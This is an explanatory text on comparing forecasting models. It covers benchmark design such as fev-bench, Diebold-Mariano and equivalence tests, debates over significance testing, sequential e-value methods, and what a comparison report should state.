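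A larger collection leaves less room for selection and gives more precise comparisons. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 forecasting tasks from 96 public data sets, each task defined by a data set, a horizon and a scoring rule. Most tasks use several forecast origins, but a data set with more than 2,000 series gets only one. The 30,490 series in the M5 data set all come from one American retailer over the same dates, so a single origin there may give much less information than 30,490 independent series would.

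The benchmark summarises the scores in two ways. A model's **average win rate** is the share of its head-to-head comparisons that it wins, over all tasks and rivals. It contains the same information as the average rank $R$, since with $k$ models $R = 1 + (k-1)(1-W)$, where $W$ is the win rate. The **skill score** takes the seasonal naive forecast as its reference and combines the tasks with a geometric mean:

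$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{i=1}^{100} \frac{E_i}{E_{i,\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/100}$$

Here $E_i$ is the model's error on task $i$, and the formula limits each ratio to the range from 0.01 to 100. It multiplies the ratios instead of adding them, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. An ordinary average of those two ratios would be 1.25, which would make the model look worse overall.

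Shchur and colleagues test whether one model reliably beats another with a paired bootstrap that resamples tasks instead of days. They draw 1,000 resamples and compute percentile intervals for one model's win rate and skill score against the other. If A beats B on 60 of 100 tasks, the interval for A's win rate runs from about 50% to 70%.

These intervals show how much a result depends on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. They also allow for luck within a single task's test period, which adds to the variation between tasks, but not for luck that many tasks share. If the 100 tasks came in 25 groups of four, and the tasks in each group always gave the same result, the interval in the example should run from about 41% to 79%. Shchur and colleagues reduce this problem by rarely using a data set twice, but 66 of the 96 data sets come from energy, retail and cloud computing. They found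 that giving each domain equal weight left the ranking nearly unchanged, which supports the order of the models but does not show that the intervals are wide enough.

The intervals also treat each pretrained model as fixed, so they leave out the variation between training runs. The 21 models form 210 pairs, and the intervals are not corrected for that many comparisons.

The table shows some of the standings from the paper's 2026 revision. The first two result columns use a quantile loss, which scores a range of forecast quantiles, and the third uses MASE.

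| Model | Average win rate | Skill score, quantile loss | Skill score, MASE | Tasks with a substituted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 35.5% | 0 |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | 30.0% | 1 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 30.2% | 10 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 67.4% | 39.3% | 27.2% | 28 |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 0 |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% | 16.4% | 4 |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

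Chronos-2 was significantly ahead of every other model, while the difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 was not significant. Amazon researchers developed both Chronos-2 and the benchmark. Part of the model's lead comes from its use of covariates (extra inputs such as planned promotions or weather forecasts). On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, its skill score was 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. Most of the other pretrained models do not use covariates, so Chronos-2's lead would probably have been smaller on a benchmark with fewer of these tasks.

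The last column is needed because some pretrained models had been trained on data from the benchmark. Developers report any such overlap, and Shchur and colleagues replace the model's score on those tasks with that of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. This replaced more than a quarter of Moirai-2.0's scores. Models that crash on a task receive the seasonal naive forecast's score. Dropping Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks with reported overlap did not change the order of the remaining models.

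Developers have an incentive to keep the benchmark out of their training data. NX-AI trained *TiRex-2-fevbench*, a version of the newer TiRex-2, on data sets that don't overlap with the benchmark. Collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist would rule out leakage, but it would take months to build up even a short test period.

### Twenty-five financial data sets

A general benchmark may be a poor guide to a particular field. Bejarano, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*, compared 11 methods with a historical average on 25 data sets. They cleaned each data set by the standard procedure for its market and used the same cleaning for every method, because differences in cleaning can look like differences in skill. Every method forecast each series using only that series' past values.

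The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) groups the methods into families in its summary of the results. The table shows the median R-squared, measured here against the historical average, so zero means no improvement on that average.

| Type of data | Data sets | Classical methods | Hybrid methods | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis spreads | 5 | 0.569 | 0.621 | 0.624 |
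| Asset returns | 12 | −0.038 | −0.025 | −0.029 |
| Bank and other indicators | 8 | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.044 |
| All | 25 | −0.015 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

No family of models predicted returns better than the historical average. Basis spreads, the price gaps between closely related instruments, were much more predictable, partly because funding pressure recurs at the end of each quarter. Over all 25 data sets, deep learning has the highest median R-squared, but classical methods have the highest mean, 0.132 against 0.024.

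On basis spreads, the median MASE was 0.69 for classical methods and 0.49 for deep learning, a reduction of about 29%. This is a smaller improvement than the doubling of predictive accuracy that the Office of Financial Research describes for the newer methods. The published table lists 30 observations for deep learning on these spreads, but they come from six methods applied to the same five data sets. Even if one method had beaten another on all five, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.0625. Spreads also tend to widen together when funding is scarce, so the five data sets probably carry less information than five independent ones.

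## Reading an inconclusive result, and deciding all the same

Many short comparisons end without a significant difference. This means that the data are compatible with no difference between the models, but on a short test set they are usually compatible with large differences too. The test therefore doesn't show that the models are equally good or that the simpler one should be kept, though people often draw both conclusions.

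In the 90-day electricity example, B's MAE is 0.5 euros lower than A's, and the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −0.45 to 1.45 euros. A true gap of 1 euro fits these data as well as a true gap of zero, because both are 0.5 euros from the observed gap. The data therefore give no reason to report "no difference" rather than a difference of 1 euro.

### Two readings of one test on the S&P 500

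In the S&P 500 benchmark by Sitaula and Opitz, no model had a lower average RMSE than the naive forecast. The benchmark also includes Diebold-Mariano (DM) tests of two network designs, a three-layer recurrent network (RNN) and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. Sitaula and Opitz trained ten copies of each with different seeds, averaged the ten forecasts, and compared the result with the naive forecast over 966 trading days. The loss difference is the network's squared error minus the naive forecast's, so a positive average difference favours the naive forecast. Dividing each average difference by its DM statistic gives the standard error, which is used to calculate the intervals in the table.

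| Forecast | RMSE | Mean gap in squared error | DM statistic | p-value | 95% interval for the gap | Interval as a share of the naive MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 53.16 | 0 | | | | |
| LSTM ensemble | 53.90 | +79.5 | 1.35 | 0.178 | −36 to 195 | −1.3% to 6.9% |
| RNN ensemble | 53.71 | +58.5 | 1.15 | 0.250 | −41 to 158 | −1.5% to 5.6% |

Sitaula and Opitz write that the test set lacks the power to show any meaningful difference. They also write that the failure to reject is informative, because it means any improvement the networks make on the naive forecast is too small to detect in 966 days.

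The right reading depends on the size of the gain. According to Sitaula and Opitz, common evaluation mistakes can make a network's RMSE appear 30–40% lower than the naive forecast's, which is equivalent to an MSE at least 51% lower. The intervals rule out a gain that large, along with any gain of more than about 1.5% in MSE. The test had plenty of power to detect an MSE gain of 51% or more, and it found none.

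The complaint about power is correct for smaller gains. If the LSTM ensemble truly had a 1% lower MSE, a test on 966 days would have about an 8% chance of detecting it, and 80% power would take roughly 130 years of trading days. Sitaula and Opitz point out that even modest predictive edges can be valuable to traders, so "no value" is too strong a conclusion. The results also don't establish that the naive forecast is better, since both intervals include zero.

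Sitaula and Opitz picked the two designs after scoring 24 designs on the same 966 days, which favours the networks and makes a large hidden gain even less likely. All ten copies of the RNN also had a higher RMSE than the naive forecast, with scores from 53.24 to 54.41, but these are not ten independent pieces of evidence because the copies learned from the same data and forecast the same days.

### Testing for equivalence

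An analyst who wants to show that two models are practically equal needs a test designed for that purpose. The analyst first states a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference, and then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that B is better by at least the margin and one of the hypothesis that A is. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the true gap is probably inside the margin. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

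The table applies this to the electricity example with a margin of 0.5 euros and some invented results from longer tests.

| Test days | Observed gap (euros) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.5 | −0.45 to 1.45 | −0.29 to 1.29 | Inconclusive |
| 720 | 0.1 | −0.23 to 0.43 | −0.18 to 0.38 | Equivalent |
| 720 | 0.9 | 0.57 to 1.23 | 0.62 to 1.18 | B is better by more than the margin |
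| 2,880 | 0.2 | 0.03 to 0.37 | 0.06 to 0.34 | B is better, but by too little to matter |

The Diebold-Mariano test is non-significant for both of the first two rows, but only the second supports a claim of equality. If the models were exactly equal, a test would need about 720 days to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within this margin, slightly more than the 660 days needed to detect a true gap of 0.5 euros.

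A claim that a complex model offers no worthwhile gain needs only one of the two one-sided tests. If Sitaula and Opitz had stated in advance that only a 2% reduction in MSE would matter, the one-sided p-value against a gain of that size would have been about 0.01 for both ensembles, enough to justify saying that the networks offer no worthwhile gain. The margin has to be chosen before the results are known, because any two models would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough.

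### Armstrong's case against significance tests

Armstrong (2007) argues in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* that researchers should stop using significance tests. The null hypothesis is usually one that nobody believes, so researchers learn nothing by rejecting it. Journals tend not to publish non-significant results. The tests also distract researchers from the size of an effect, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

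One of Armstrong's examples concerns mail surveys, where the people who don't reply may differ from those who do. In 92% of 38 studies, significance tests led the researchers to conclude that they didn't need to correct for this. Armstrong and a co-author estimated that the researchers should have corrected 111 variables. In another example, Goodwin and Lawton found in a simulation that always correcting judgmental forecasts for bias gave better accuracy than correcting only when a test found the bias significant.

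Armstrong's main example is the M3-Competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. Its organisers reported that the average of three methods had an error 4.7% lower than that of its typical component. Koning, Franses, Hibon and Stekler later applied significance tests and concluded that the combination had not been proven superior. According to Armstrong, they should have compared the combination with a typical component instead of the best one, because a forecaster doesn't know in advance which method will be best. Armstrong lists 30 earlier comparisons in which combining always beat the typical component, with error reductions from 3.4% to 24.2% and an average of 12.5%. Several involved fewer than 20 forecasts, and Armstrong expects that significance tests would have led people to dismiss those.

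The 30 wins are less impressive than they look because, as with the earlier ensembles of networks, averaging forecasts can't give a higher absolute, squared or percentage error than the components have on average. If "typical" means that average error, combining could hardly have done worse. The list is informative about the size of the reductions, which supports Armstrong's point that researchers should report sizes.

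Keith Ord, Herman Stekler and Paul Goodwin wrote commentaries on the article. In a reply, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), Armstrong reports that all three agreed that researchers often misuse the tests and readers misinterpret them. Two rejected the claim that the tests are unnecessary even when people use them properly.

In practice, the disagreement is smaller than the title suggests. Armstrong recommends confidence intervals, which need the same long-run variance as the test and exclude zero exactly when the test rejects the null hypothesis. They are harder to misread, but just as unreliable with 90 days of correlated data.

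### Kunst's "demilitarized zone"

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, objects that a forecaster has to choose a model even when the test result falls in what Kunst calls a "demilitarized zone", where neither model ranks first. Scientists have a reason to be conservative about new claims, but Kunst sees no such reason in forecasting, because using a more sophisticated model has little downside. The null hypothesis is also implausible, since two simplified models of a complicated economy will hardly ever have exactly the same expected loss.

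Kunst simulated series from ARMA(1,1) processes, in which each value depends on both the previous value and the previous random shock. One forecasting model used only the previous value, and the other used only the previous shock. Kunst fitted both to 100 observations and ran a Diebold-Mariano test on ten one-step forecasts. Averaged over the simulated processes, the test was inconclusive in about 90% of cases.

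Ten forecasts are too few for any test to separate similar models, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to a year of data. Kunst's argument about decisions doesn't depend on that figure, though. Kunst also concedes that preferring simple models might improve forecasts in some situations, which simulations can test.

### Does the test lead to better forecasts?

*On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test* (Costantini and Kunst, 2011) compares two rules for choosing a model. The first picks the model with the lower MSE on held-out data. The second keeps the simpler model unless the Diebold-Mariano test finds the other significantly better at the 5% level. In this first version of the study, the second rule gave worse forecasts for most of the simulated ARMA(1,1) processes. It helped mainly when the simpler model was exactly right.

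This is probably because a needlessly large model already tends to forecast worse on held-out data. In simulations where the simpler model was correct, the first rule wrongly selected the larger one only about 15–20% of the time. Requiring significance as well makes the larger model much harder to select, so it is rejected in many cases where it would have forecast better.

Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, again used four kinds of simulated data and added other rules, such as choosing by the AIC. For a series of 100 observations, the procedure was as follows:

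1. Fit both models to the first 51 observations and forecast the next one. Add that observation, refit and repeat until observation 99.
2. Choose a model by one of the rules.
3. Use it to forecast observation 100 and record the squared error.
4. Repeat with 1,000 simulated series and average the squared errors.

The table shows some of the results. In each row, the benchmark is an autoregression, which uses only past values, and the rival is an ARMA model, which also uses past shocks. The MSEs can be compared only within a row.

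| Simulated data | Observations | Always the benchmark | Always the rival | Lower MSE | Benchmark unless the DM test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process for which the rival is correct | 200 | 1.164 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 1.040 |
| Process for which neither is correct | 200 | 1.472 | 2.094 | 1.496 | 1.469 |
| US output growth | 100 | 1.115 | 1.133 | 1.113 | 1.112 |
| US output growth | 200 | 1.037 | 1.044 | 1.041 | 1.038 |
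| UK inflation | 100 | 0.174 | 0.197 | 0.183 | 0.181 |
| UK inflation | 200 | 0.183 | 0.206 | 0.191 | 0.183 |

When the rival was correct, requiring a significant test result raised the MSE by about 5%. When the benchmark was better, it lowered the MSE by about 1% to 4% or made almost no difference. For US output growth with 100 observations, the test-based rule gave the better forecast in 123 simulated series, the worse one in 122, and the same forecast as the other rule in the rest. Costantini and Kunst compare the benefit of the test to tossing a coin. Differences of a fraction of a percent in the table may be simulation noise.

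Their conclusion that the test was harmful in all the inflation simulations is somewhat harsher than their results, since the test lowered the MSE at both sample sizes in the table above. In the journal version, Costantini and Kunst (2021) acknowledge some gains from testing in small samples, particularly with bootstrap thresholds. They still find that the evidence against testing outweighs the evidence for it, and that choosing the model with the lower error without a test was best in many cases.

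*Selecting a model for forecasting* also supports looser thresholds. It recommends keeping a variable if its true coefficient is larger than the standard error of its estimate, even if the process breaks around the forecast date. In the earlier example of a price rising 0.1 euros a day, estimating the trend began to help at 100 training days, when its standard error fell to 0.1 euros. A significance test usually requires an estimate about twice its standard error.

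### When to choose the model with the lower error

In the electricity example, suppose one model's true MAE is 0.5 euros lower than the other's. The better model then has the lower MAE in about 85% of 90-day test periods. Someone who always chooses the model with the lower MAE picks the worse one about 15% of the time, which adds 0.08 euros to the error per forecast on average.

Someone who keeps A unless B is significantly better loses almost nothing if A is the better model. If B is better, they still keep A in 82% of test periods, at an average cost of 0.41 euros. Keeping A by default is therefore the better rule only if, before the test, A was at least 4.5 times as likely as B to be the better model.

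Choosing the model with the lower error is usually right when both models are ready to run, switching costs little, and the analyst had no strong reason to prefer either. This choice doesn't require a significant result, but it isn't grounds for claiming that the chosen model is better. The observed gap is usually larger than the true benefit. If true gaps between models like these are typically about 0.5 euros in either direction, an observed gap of 0.5 over 90 days implies an expected gain of about 0.26 euros and a probability of about 77% that B is better. A switch that costs the equivalent of 0.30 euros per forecast would then not be worthwhile.

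The analyst sometimes has good reason to demand more evidence. If B won after a search through 20 candidates, most of its lead may be luck. If the test covered only summer, the lead may disappear in winter. The analyst should also require stronger evidence for a model that is expensive to maintain, or hard to replace once other systems depend on it, and can set the threshold directly from those costs.

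### Testing while the data accumulate

A user who can't wait a year might run a Diebold-Mariano test each month on all the data so far and stop at the first significant result. If the models are equally good, the probability of at least one false positive rises with each test, to about 14% after five months and about 20% after twelve, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) explains that classical tests of whether forecast probabilities match observed frequencies are likewise valid only if the analyst fixes the evaluation period in advance.

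If the analyst plans twelve monthly tests, raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.6 keeps the total chance of a false positive near 5%. Methods based on e-values need no schedule. An e-value works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. The analyst can therefore check every day and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the e-value reaches 20.

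Henzi and Ziegel developed such a test for probability forecasts in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021). Suppose forecaster P gives a 70% chance of rain and forecaster Q gives 40%. The loss is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. If it rains, the losses are 0.09 and 0.36, so P wins by 0.27. If it stays dry, they are 0.49 and 0.16, so P loses by 0.33. To test the null hypothesis that Q is at least as good, the analyst multiplies the capital by

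$$1+\lambda \ \text{ if it rains} \qquad 1-\lambda\,\frac{0.33}{0.27} \ \text{ if it stays dry}$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the outcome. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the factors are 1.5 and 0.39. If the true chance of rain is 55%, halfway between the forecasts, P and Q have the same expected loss and the average factor is exactly 1. Eight rainy days in a row with these forecasts would raise the capital to 25.6, enough to reject the null hypothesis.

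E-values are also convenient for combining results from several sites, because their average is also an e-value. An analyst with ten sites that share the same weather can average the ten e-values without estimating the correlation between them.

This test's null hypothesis is that Q is at least as good as P on every occasion, so rejecting it shows only that P was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead test whether one forecaster is better on average over the period so far. They also construct a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that the analyst updates with each new forecast. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true average difference up to its date, so the analyst can stop whenever the result is clear enough.

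Choe and Ramdas compared the win probabilities that the website FiveThirtyEight gave for 25,165 American baseball games with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. The intervals favoured the betting odds from about the 10,000th game, roughly in the fourth season.

Continuous checking makes the intervals wider. In one common version, based on a normal approximation, the interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. On day 90 of the electricity example, it would run from about −0.97 to 1.97 euros. Matching the width of an ordinary interval takes about 2.4 times as many days. The main method of Choe and Ramdas also needs a loss with a fixed maximum, which price errors don't have, though they offer alternatives for unbounded losses. A sequential test can stop early when one model is far better, but it can't give a clear answer with 90 days of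 data when the gap is small.

### What to do with a few months of data

The quickest remedy for an inconclusive result is to forecast more dates that have already passed. If the record goes back far enough, running both models from earlier origins could extend the test from 90 days to 660. This doesn't work for dates that the developers used for tuning or, with a pretrained model, for training. Data from other sites can also help if the loss differences are only weakly correlated across sites.

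If the result is still inconclusive, the user can average the two forecasts. In the electricity example, the average can't have an MAE above 9.75 euros, which is 0.25 euros higher than B's. When two models make similar mistakes, averaging mostly just protects against choosing the worse one. The absolute errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.92, and with normally distributed errors the average would have an MAE of about 9.7 euros, slightly worse than B's 9.5. If the errors themselves had a correlation of only 0.7, the average would have an MAE of about 9.0 euros, better than either model.

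The user can also run both models in parallel on new data. Nobody can have tuned either model on future prices, and a full year covers every season. Before the run begins, the user should write down the end date, the loss, the test and the smallest gap that matters. A year of data gives the test only about a 55% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5 euros, so the plan should also name the model to use if the result is inconclusive again.

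### What to report

A report on a comparison should state:

- the dates of the test period, the number of forecasts, the horizon, and how often the modeller refitted the models;
- the loss, the reason for choosing it, and whether the modeller chose it before seeing the scores;
- the mean loss difference with a confidence interval, and how the interval allows for autocorrelation;
- the scores of a naive forecast on the same days;
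- the number of models, settings and test periods that the modeller tried, including the ones that failed;
- the smallest gap that would matter to the user;
- the conditions that the test period did not include.

A good sentence for the electricity example would be "Over 90 one-day-ahead forecasts from June to August, model B's MAE was 0.5 euros lower than model A's (95% interval from 1.45 lower to 0.45 higher), so we will use B for now and compare the two again after a full year."

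An overclaiming sentence would be: "Model B outperforms model A by 5% and generalises better to unseen data."
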